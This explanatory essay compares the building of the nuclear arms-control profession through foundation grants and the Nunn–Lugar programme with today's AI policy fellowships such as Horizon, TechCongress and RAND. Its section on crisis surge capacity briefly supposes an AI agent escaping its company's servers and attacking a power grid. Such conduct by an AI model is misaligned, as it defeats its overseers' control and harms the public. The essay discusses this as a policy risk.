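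In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received the first and largest grant, about $3 million. Cornell got $400,000 over five years, and Ford also supported centres at Stanford and MIT and in Geneva. Harvard's programme paid for 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year and had 21 research fellows in its second. More than 400 fellows passed through it over the next quarter-century.

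Four years later Ford gave Harvard another $4 million to turn the programme into the Center for Science and International Affairs. The Harvard Crimson's *4 Million Granted to Kennedy School* reports that the centre would do research, teach and assess policy. The money also provided a permanent endowment. In another Crimson article, *A 4 Million Vote of Confidence*, an associate dean said that the endowment would spare the programme from taking on "job shop" studies for the government or living on annual grants.

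An endowment protects a centre only if the university meets its own commitments. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell $500,000 for an endowment, and Cornell agreed to add $250,000 and to pay the programme a further $30,000 a year, rising over time. Five years later a Cornell vice-president wrote in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" in its commitments to Ford. Members of the programme tried for decades to get the money, without success. Bundy had left the foundation in 1979, and Ford turned to other causes after the Cold War.

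Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which physicists founded in 1974, is one such centre. Its directors describe it in *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and Von Hippel, 2023). Young scientists learn by working with senior researchers on a real policy question, and some of these collaborations last a whole career. The programme edits a technical journal, and since 1998 it has brought Indian and Pakistani physicists together to study the danger of nuclear war in South Asia.

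Some of the people Princeton's programme trained have founded similar programmes in the United States and abroad. A centre can add to a profession this way without growing much itself, because each new programme trains its own students. It also needs steady support. Princeton's programme has received more than $18 million from MacArthur since 2001. Mian and Von Hippel, writing on MacArthur's website, do not report how many of their former students stayed in the field.

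### MacArthur and Carnegie widen the field

MacArthur set up its peace and security programme in 1984 at the urging of a board member, Jerome Wiesner, whose career links the programme to the first arms controllers. In the 1950s he was staff director of a government study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. The study convinced him that no amount of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life, and he turned to disarmament. He was later a science adviser to Kennedy.

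The centres that Ford had paid for were training new people, but Wiesner thought too many experts still thought alike. The Vietnam War had put many young people off working on security. Wiesner wanted graduate students who would ask established scholars "rude questions", as MacArthur staff recall in Benedict, Platz and Schlater, *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*. MacArthur paid for fellowships at leading universities and gave research and writing grants to journalists, activists and independent analysts. In seven years its first director, Ruth Adams, gave out $133 million to 655 recipients.

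In the late 1980s, a MacArthur grant paid for American scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take measurements with their Soviet colleagues. John Holdren, a physicist then on MacArthur's board and later President Obama's science adviser, doubted that anyone else would have funded the trip.

Since 1984 MacArthur has made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million, or roughly $14 million a year. It helped Stanford's centre grow from what its former programme director calls "a tiny little program". It also supported the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, home of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which William Potter founded in 1989. Monterey was closer to a professional school because it taught non-proliferation policy to students who had not trained as physicists.

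The Carnegie Corporation of New York was the other large donor, and the smaller Ploughshares Fund joined them in 1981. Michael Krepon, a MacArthur grantee and co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, says people like him could not have made a career in arms control without such donors. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon divides the community these donors supported into academics who write about policy, activists, and groups of technical specialists.

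Fellowships remain the usual way into the profession. Princeton has recently hosted students, visitors and postdoctoral researchers from more than a dozen countries, and runs a school for early-career scientists. A MacArthur grant supported the doctoral work of Heather Williams, who now directs the nuclear project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. She told the MacArthur Foundation that it had invested in people who were committed to the subject but could not see how to make a living from it. AI fellowships have copied the idea of paying for a specialist's first job.

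### How research became the Nunn–Lugar programme

The profession's supporters most often cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as proof that training experts is worthwhile. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, and bombs or nuclear material might have ended up with new governments, thieves or terrorists. That December President George H. W. Bush signed a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on helping to secure and destroy the weapons. People soon named the programme after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

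The usual account has six links, and the evidence for them varies.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations paid researchers | The foundations' own accounts of their grants | Documented |
| The researchers developed the idea | Their papers and books | Documented, though accounts credit different institutions |
| They persuaded the senators | A grantmaker's recollection and a later tribute from Nunn | Plausible, but the date is wrong |
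| Congress passed a law | The law itself | Documented |
| The programme destroyed weapons | Several published totals | Documented, but the totals disagree |
| The weapons would otherwise have remained | The opinion of people in the field | Inferred |

The idea was "cooperative security", meaning that countries would be safer if they solved common problems together than if they threatened each other. MacArthur supported John Steinbruner, Janne Nolan, Ashton Carter and William Perry, who published work on it. American planners had treated the strength of the Soviet arsenal as the danger for forty years. The four argued that the danger in 1991 was that Moscow might be too weak to look after its weapons, and that the United States could reduce that danger by helping its old enemy.

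Other accounts credit different institutions and funders. Rohlfing attributes the concept to Harvard scholars funded by Carnegie, while Krepon names Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution. These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because Carter worked at Harvard, Perry at Stanford and Steinbruner at Brookings, and a researcher could have more than one donor. However, at least two foundations can claim the same success, so adding up the achievements each one lists would count it twice.

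The link between the researchers and the senators is the hardest to establish. MacArthur and other donors paid for meetings where members of Congress, most of whom knew more about domestic policy, could discuss international security with experts. Kennette Benedict, the former director of MacArthur's programme, and her colleagues report that at one of these meetings, "around 1992", experts supported by MacArthur began talking to Nunn and Lugar about cooperative security, and that the Nunn-Lugar programme grew out of those talks. But the law that created the programme was signed in December 1991, so talks that began in 1992 cannot have led to it. Benedict was speaking decades later and may have been a year or so out, or she may have been remembering a discussion of how to expand the programme.

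MacArthur's website also carries a video of Nunn talking about the foundation's contribution. Politicians rarely credit outsiders for their laws, so his tribute is useful evidence, although MacArthur chose to publish it. Nunn also had his own reasons to act. As chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, he had followed Soviet weapons for years and already knew they were dangerous. The researchers may have mattered more for giving him a workable plan than for alerting him to the danger. Winning him over was worth much more than winning over a senator who didn't chair a committee, because his position allowed him to act on the plan.

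Perry and Carter then joined the Clinton administration, where they helped run the programme that had grown out of their research, and each eventually became defence secretary. Their appointments show why a profession can be more useful than a series of briefings. As officials, Perry and Carter could carry out their ideas themselves, whereas an adviser who only briefs a senator has no control over what officials do with the advice.

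Sources agree that the programme destroyed many weapons, but they give very different totals. Rohlfing credits it with dismantling more than 13,000 warheads and almost 1,500 missiles. Benedict and colleagues report more than 28,000 warheads deactivated in Russia and 13,000 in the United States. The MacArthur Foundation quotes Benedict as saying that the total number of warheads fell from 68,000 to about 12,700 because of the grantees' ideas.

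The larger numbers overstate the programme's effect. The programme helped former Soviet republics, so it did not pay to dismantle American warheads. Rohlfing's figure would account for roughly a quarter of the total fall of about 55,000. The United States and the Soviet Union had also signed a treaty to cut their long-range weapons in July 1991, before the programme existed, so Russia would have retired some of its warheads anyway. Russia was short of cash, so American money probably mattered most in making the work faster and safer. Benedict's view that the weapons "might have stayed put" without the people who developed the idea could be right for some of the weapons, but not for all.

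### Living on a few donors

Private money for nuclear policy has always come from a small number of foundations. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates the total at about $47 million a year, based on data from a network of donors. MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, nearly a third of the total. By comparison, the American government was spending $63.4 billion a year, most of it on nuclear weapons.

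Rohlfing gives a higher total of roughly $85 million a year and says, citing MacArthur's own analysis, that the foundation's departure would reduce it by 45 per cent. That implies MacArthur was giving about $38 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the $550 million it reports giving over four decades. The two estimates may cover different kinds of grants, but Toma's figure for MacArthur fits the foundation's published total much better. By either estimate, MacArthur's board alone could remove between a third and a half of the field's private income.

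MacArthur supported several of the largest groups, which had other donors, but also smaller ones that had hardly any and so depended on it more. Toma calls the foundation a "keystone" for this reason. She adds that a donor can harm a group by leaving, but also by giving it enough to stay open and never enough to do its job properly.

Other donors besides Ford had also left before MacArthur. The W. Alton Jones Foundation had closed, and the Hewlett Foundation had ended its nuclear programme. Government support was no more dependable. In 2008 the Pentagon began a programme to fund university social science research, initially at $15 million to $20 million a year, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

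### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur reorganised its nuclear grants as a "Big Bet", its term for a large, time-limited programme to solve a major problem. The programme focused on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Carl Robichaud, who used to run Carnegie's nuclear grants, said at the event where Rohlfing spoke that MacArthur had wanted to minimise and eliminate all such material within ten years. That goal was never likely to be met, because governments with nuclear weapons own much of the material and want to keep it.

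MacArthur hired outside evaluators, who reported in 2021. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, Robichaud says they found that the programme was having a significant effect but saw no clear route from its achievements to its goal. The number of nuclear weapons in the world had barely changed since 2015, and the treaties and institutions that restrained them had weakened considerably. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. It added a final $30 million in grants for 2021 to 2023, partly to bring in people from more varied backgrounds and support important organisations.

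The foundation's explanation is that Big Bets are temporary by design and that this one would not meet its goals in time. Rohlfing noted that the decision coincided with a change of leadership and a shift towards social justice and climate change. She also blamed her own profession for describing nuclear danger in language that few outsiders could follow. Krepon, who was angrier, pointed out that the new leadership planned a bet on ending homelessness, a problem that would also remain when the bet ended.

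The dispute is partly about how to judge this kind of work. Robichaud argues on the Hear This Idea podcast that a donor can reasonably take credit when something good starts or speeds up. It is much harder to show that a bad trend would have been worse without the donor's money, yet limiting the harm may be all a nuclear foundation can achieve in a decade when governments are rearming. A board that asks for visible progress every year will tend to abandon such a problem just as it becomes more dangerous.

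This is a fair criticism of the goal MacArthur chose, but if grants can succeed while the world gets worse, a board needs another way to recognise grants that do nothing. Krepon says every big annual bet MacArthur placed on preventing nuclear war succeeded, and he counts each year without a catastrophe as a success. By that standard, no grant could fail until a nuclear catastrophe happened. Evaluators can do better by looking at smaller results, such as whether officials used a piece of research or where a centre's fellows went to work.

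Nunn–Lugar is the best argument for training experts long before they are needed. When the Soviet Union collapsed, several researchers had already spent years studying its weapons and knew people in Congress. No foundation could have trained them in the few months between the first signs of collapse and the passage of the law. Robichaud argues that governments will suddenly need experts again one day, and will have them only if somebody pays for their training beforehand.

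### What happened to the jobs

The field lost funding gradually. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, hired Robichaud and planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. MacArthur's last grants covered the gap until the end of 2023. After that, Toma expected annual giving to fall by about $5 million, to $42 million, if no other donor changed its plans. She was arguing for new donors, and a fund concerned with the timing of donations had paid for part of her report.

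If each post cost $150,000 a year, MacArthur's $15 million would have supported about 100 people, and the whole $47 million just over 300. The expected gap of $5 million equals about 33 posts. These figures are illustrative, because grants also pay for travel, offices and events. But they show that the independent part of the profession is so small that losing a few dozen posts could leave some subjects with no full-time specialist outside government.

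In June 2022, while MacArthur was still paying out its final grants, Toma was very confident in predicting that the foundation's withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Rohlfing had already said in 2021 that young people were leaving because they saw no career ladder. They cannot have been reacting to the end of the grants, which had not yet happened, so the shortage of secure jobs was older than MacArthur's decision. Neither Toma nor Rohlfing recorded how many people left or where they went.

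## Fellowships that place AI specialists in government

A placement fellowship selects specialists and pays or arranges for them to work in a government office or think tank. Ford and MacArthur mostly paid their nuclear fellows to do research at universities, and some of them later joined the government. The main AI programmes instead choose people who already know a technology, teach them in a few weeks how Washington makes policy, and help them find a post in a Senate office or federal agency a few months later.

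### Whose model they follow

Travis Moore founded TechCongress, which brings technologists into congressional offices, after six years as an aide to a Democratic House member. He kept getting technology questions in that job and could find few experts to ask. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that he modelled TechCongress on a health policy fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

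Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, traces its fellowship to his time recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting people who understood AI very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, so CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He could offer the technologists advice but knew of few programmes that would train them.

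Neither man mentions nuclear policy as an inspiration. The comparison comes from outside, and it works best for how money and people moved. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, much as Ford had paid for Harvard's centre. Zwetsloot went from CSET to Horizon. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, went to the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, which had employed some of the early nuclear strategists and now trains AI policy specialists. But Harvard's fellows were researchers who developed new ideas about arms control, while Horizon mainly teaches experts how to help an office that already has its own priorities.

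Jones (2025) proposes recruiting nuclear specialists to work on AI safety, rather than imitating their careers. His commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, is titled *From nuclear stability to AI safety*. He argues that these specialists already understand technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and know how rival governments can agree on norms. He suggests that they help AI companies improve their responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary rules about what precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous. They could also invite company staff to the informal talks that diplomats and outside experts use to explore agreements. For export controls on AI, he points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules on selling nuclear equipment.

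Jones acknowledges that AI is harder to contain than nuclear technology and that inspectors have no reliable way to verify compliance. His proposal could still supply experienced negotiators sooner than training new ones would, although they would first have to learn how developers build and test models. It could also take people from the nuclear field, which has few to spare. If private donors pay for only about 300 nuclear specialists, as estimated in the earlier illustrative calculation, losing 30 to AI would reduce their number by a tenth.

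### From application to a desk in Washington

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms of Horizon's 2027 fellowship. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid test. They need to know AI, biotechnology or another new technology, but don't need policy experience. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026.

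From January to March, fellows train part-time and online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy. In April and May they look for a host office. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive more than one offer. They usually start in the summer and can stay for up to two years.

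The host office directs the fellow's work, and Horizon pays the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to do this in Congress and federal agencies. A busy congressional office gets an expert without paying a salary. Horizon does not assign fellows to offices or tell them what to work on, so its influence comes mostly from choosing the fellows and deciding what they learn in training.

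Fellows' work varies widely. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one early fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID home tests and masks. Others studied Russian biotechnology or ways to audit AI tools for fairness. A fellow can therefore do what Horizon hoped without ever working on catastrophic risk.

Horizon will pay junior fellows a base salary of $78,000, ordinary fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000. Including benefits, training and the maximum relocation allowance, an ordinary fellow costs about $153,000 in the first year. A class of 35 ordinary fellows would cost about $5.4 million, excluding pay for Horizon's own staff.

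These salaries have risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior ones $70,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The increase of nearly a quarter for non-junior fellows makes it harder to avoid attracting such people, though some of the increase only offsets inflation.

### TechCongress and RAND

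TechCongress is older than Horizon and works mainly with Congress. The figures below come from the programmes themselves or from people who run them.

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| First fellows | 2022 | 2015 |
| Hosts | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | congressional offices and committees |
| Fellows placed | over 80, plus 35 in 2026 | nearly 140, including 15 in 2026 |
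| Later careers | over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs | two-thirds in public service or non-profits |

The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives its totals in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*. Khan, who manages programmes and outreach at TechCongress, gives its total in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

The career figures in the table count different kinds of job. Horizon's 90 per cent includes jobs at think tanks, and TechCongress's two-thirds includes jobs at any non-profit. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) also reports that 35 of the programme's first 130 fellows, or 27 per cent, became full-time congressional staffers. One of them, Connor Sandagata, stayed on to advise Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data centre permits. Horizon's percentage cannot be compared with that 27 per cent without knowing how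 many Horizon alumni work at think tanks.

AI is also only part of what TechCongress fellows do. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the duties of the 15 fellows for 2026. Nine have AI in their portfolios, but none of the descriptions mentions extinction or loss of control. One fellow is helping the House Appropriations Committee run its meetings more efficiently. Khan writes that TechCongress is concentrating on climate and energy, government innovation, and scientific research for 2027. Many of its alumni are general technologists whom Congress needed anyway, so counting them all as AI safety specialists would exaggerate the size of that field.

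RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship is closer to the old nuclear research centres, because the fellows work for RAND. They do research with a RAND expert as mentor, usually for six months, and can renew for up to three years. According to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, American stipends range from $40,000 to $200,000, and applicants must be able to get a security clearance. A cleared researcher can later move into a defence or intelligence job with less delay. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident*, a job advertisement, says alumni of the centre that runs the fellowship have gone to the National Security Council, the Pentagon, Congress and the American and British AI institutes. It also names Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that the government may want to regulate. The advertisement doesn't give numbers for each employer, so it doesn't show whether the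 fellowship sends more people to government than to these companies.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, a Politico investigation described Horizon as part of a network through which Open Philanthropy was steering Washington's attention towards the long-term dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the fellowship's first class in 2022 and listed 15 fellows in that class, or almost $200,000 per fellow.

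Some Horizon fellows worked in offices that mattered for AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. Current and former fellows also worked on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

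Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft laws or educate legislators on subjects where their backers might benefit. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using a separate foundation to pay foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

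Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, choose applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Both pointed out that other groups also paid for technology fellows in Congress.

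A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates their answer about beliefs. In it, the foundation described the programme as open to people who shared its own concern with global catastrophic risks, but added that the programme valued a range of views and did not expect candidates to hold any particular one. That is weaker than a test of belief, but a candidate who read it would have known the funder's interests. The wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship by the time Politico published.

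Stretton also said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This is an overstatement, because the money came from a foundation, though one with ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said only a few companies could meet the requirements of a licensing system, so it would protect them from competition. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not smaller developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had spoken against licensing that June. If the fellows were promoting licensing, his opposition makes it less likely that they were doing so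 to serve Anthropic.

The concern about ideas is harder to answer than the one about profit. An organisation can influence policy without instructing fellows if it tends to choose people who already agree with it. An aide who briefs a senator helps decide which dangers the senator hears about. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden administration's plan for an AI bill of rights, feared that the network would distract Congress from present harms, because Congress might try only once to pass AI legislation before losing interest.

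Politico established that the Horizon fellows had access, but it had much less evidence of what they changed. Photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. None of this shows that a senator took a position because of a fellow. Enthusiasm for licensing faded in several offices over the following year, which suggests that any influence the fellows had was not decisive.

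### What changed after 2023

Politico soon reported on a second group of outside-funded fellows. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) wrote that technology companies were helping to pay for AI staffers in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific non-profit. The AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the programme's money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Under Stretton's rule, this was a clearer conflict than Horizon's because the companies sold products Congress might regulate.

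Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon would refuse a donor who appeared to want particular policy outcomes. That rules out an explicit agreement on policy, but donors who expect well-informed officials to take AI risk seriously don't need one.

When Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list grants of $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage money for other donors, and the filings don't show who those donors were. Skaggs's call for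 full disclosure applies to this money too.

Horizon has also become a donor, and its small grants link it financially to other fellowship programmes. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* records grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, the two groups that Zwetsloot and Levine had cited as comparable programmes.

Criticism continued after August 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows that Horizon had placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers such controls, had studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

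The newspaper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many people who worry about China want the same restrictions, so Banks could have had reason to introduce it without a Horizon fellow's influence. The count of offices does make it hard to describe the fellowship as a Democratic project.

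None of this stopped the programme from growing. Horizon's class of 2026 had 35 fellows, more than twice the 15 of 2022.

### Finding experts during a crisis

Someone who applied to Horizon by the 30 August 2026 deadline would normally start work the following summer. That wait is reasonable for someone planning a career but too long in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, describes seven AI-related crises that could happen within two to five years, including an attack on essential infrastructure using AI and a military AI failure that causes unintended escalation. The report notes that days would matter in such a crisis, while federal hiring usually takes months.

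The government can already bring people in temporarily by borrowing them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which also covers Horizon's fellows, appointing them as expert consultants, or using special rules that bypass normal competitive hiring. But it still has to process each appointment, check for conflicts of interest, and investigate the person's background before granting access to classified information. Most people with the right knowledge work outside government, many of them at AI companies. If an AI agent escaped from a company's servers and attacked a power grid, the engineers who built the agent might know best how to stop it, but their employer could also be liable for the damage, and officials would have to decide how far to trust its staff.

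O'Brien and colleagues propose doing most of the paperwork beforehand. Agencies would first list the AI security experts they already employ. A National AI Reserve Corps would then maintain a pool of outside specialists with security clearances, whom the government could call up like military reservists. Agencies could also sign "zero-hour" contracts, which promise no regular work but set the terms in case they need someone urgently. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend wider powers to hire from private companies, faster clearances, and better technical recruiters.

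The reserve corps is the most useful of these ideas, because security clearances are hard to speed up once a crisis has begun. It would need regular exercises, or its members would arrive without knowing the agency's systems or whom to ask for permission. It would also have to replace members as they changed jobs, since a researcher who joined while at a university might be working for the company under investigation when needed.

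In the summer of 2026, Horizon tried a smaller program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reports that Horizon cited a shortage of government staff who understood AI and cybersecurity. The fellowship took applications until 22 July from people with policy or government experience and aimed to place them in executive branch offices as soon as possible. It could fill vacancies faster than the usual fellowship, but it still needed a donor to fund the fellows and an agency willing to host them.

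### How many people the fellowships supply

Horizon's 2026 class of 35 fellows is large for the field. Green-Lowe counted about 258 full-time research and advocacy posts in American AI governance, so Horizon was training roughly one new person for every seven posts. The class is still small compared with the 535 voting members of Congress, and Horizon also places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks.

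If all of the first 80 fellows had finished and 90 per cent had stayed in policy or government, the programme would have supplied about 72 people. That is an upper estimate of its effect, because Horizon chooses applicants partly for their interest in public service careers, and some would have found such jobs by themselves. Horizon could estimate the effect more accurately by comparing how many fellows and how many narrowly rejected applicants worked in government five years later.

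*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues that training people for the field has been extremely effective. Coefficient Giving funds fellowships, courses, university groups and career advice. Its staff see the results more closely than most outsiders do, but they also chose the projects they are judging.

Fellowships can supply beginners more easily than experienced people. Junior fellows at Horizon can only go to think tanks, and a newcomer to Congress has little authority. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the office of the Speaker of the House, told Roll Call that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service counted for more than good ideas. For 2027 Horizon has added senior fellowships for people with about 12 years of work experience, including leadership, who may advise senior officials directly. The first Horizon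 fellows began their placements only about four years ago, so few can have reached positions like those from which William Perry and Ashton Carter ran the Nunn–Lugar programme.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the shortage is worse on the right. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he says aides keep coming to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. His organisation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. These fellows don't need help finding a government job, and they already know whom to persuade. But they have less time to learn the technology than an engineer would already have spent on it.

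Zwetsloot himself told Politico that he hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, asks why Congress borrows people it could hire. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A team at the Government Accountability Office now does part of that work, and has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern replacement would cost close to $100 million a year. The same money would pay for about 650 ordinary Horizon fellows, but the new office's staff would answer to Congress and could stay for a whole career. Kosar doubts that many politicians will ask for the money, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

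## Criticisms of the nuclear model for an AI career field

People who hold up the nuclear field as a model for AI may be making either of two independent claims. One is that AI resembles nuclear technology, so governments could control it with inspections, export rules and treaties. The other is that donors can build a profession of AI specialists much as Ford and MacArthur helped to build the nuclear one.

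Travis Moore modelled TechCongress on a fellowship for medical professionals. For this to work, congressional offices had to lack technical experts and be willing to accept them, but software did not have to resemble medicine. Conversely, a sound technical comparison between AI and nuclear weapons would not be enough to make the nuclear career model work. Even if AI chips were as scarce and easy to trace as plutonium, so that inspectors could count them, a donor who trained 200 inspectors would fail if no agency hired them or if someone built a dangerous system before they finished training.

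### How AI differs from nuclear technology

In May 2023 OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected the idea a month later. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET argued against it more fully in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) found more differences than similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Carl Robichaud, a former Carnegie grantmaker, was more hopeful in an essay for Asterisk.

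| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though developers keep finding ways to use fewer |
| Visibility | Large facilities and shipments, though some countries hid theirs | Large data centres, but outsiders cannot see what they compute |
| Copying | A stolen design still needs bomb fuel | A copied model works like the original on suitable chips |
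| Civilian use | Mainly electricity | Almost every industry |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies |

The critics disagree most about materials. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium fits that description, but they think chips don't. Although one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips, they point out that smugglers have taken many Nvidia chips to China and that Chinese manufacturers may catch up. Klyman and Piliero, however, call AI's need for physical inputs a fortunate similarity to nuclear technology, and Robichaud thinks computing power is probably the best place to apply controls.

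Smuggling alone does not show that export controls fail. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan ran a sophisticated nuclear smuggling network, yet Robichaud judges that nuclear export controls held up surprisingly well. Controls can be useful if they add cost and delay, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls gain time. The more serious problem is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas no country has found a way to make a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

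Nuclear programmes were harder to spot than critics sometimes suggest. Klyman and Piliero say that large movements of reactors, fuel and scientists are relatively easy to notice. In 1949, however, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one within months. Israel built its bomb in secret, Romania and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium, and Iraq ran a covert weapons programme while it was a party to the non-proliferation treaty.

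Nuclear inspectors have an advantage once they get inside, because they can take physical measurements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model will do something harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside the models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

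The clearest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is how easily they can be copied. Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb also spread quickly, but countries still needed years of industrial work to use it. A trained AI model is a finished product in a computer file. Once a company releases it openly, nobody can recall it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. A thief still needs chips to run a large model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Unlike nuclear controls, which can still work after a design leaks, controls on AI therefore have to work before a model leaves the company.

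The line between civilian and military use is also clearer in nuclear technology than in AI. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to let them run reactors without making bomb fuel, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is still imperfect, because the non-proliferation treaty lets countries enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so they can come close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

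This difference matters less for loss of control. The IAEA inspects civil facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. But a company could lose control of an AI system without diverting anything or having any military purpose, and an inspector who looked only for misuse would miss the danger. Robichaud recognises this when he notes that AI safety experts worry just as much about civilian systems.

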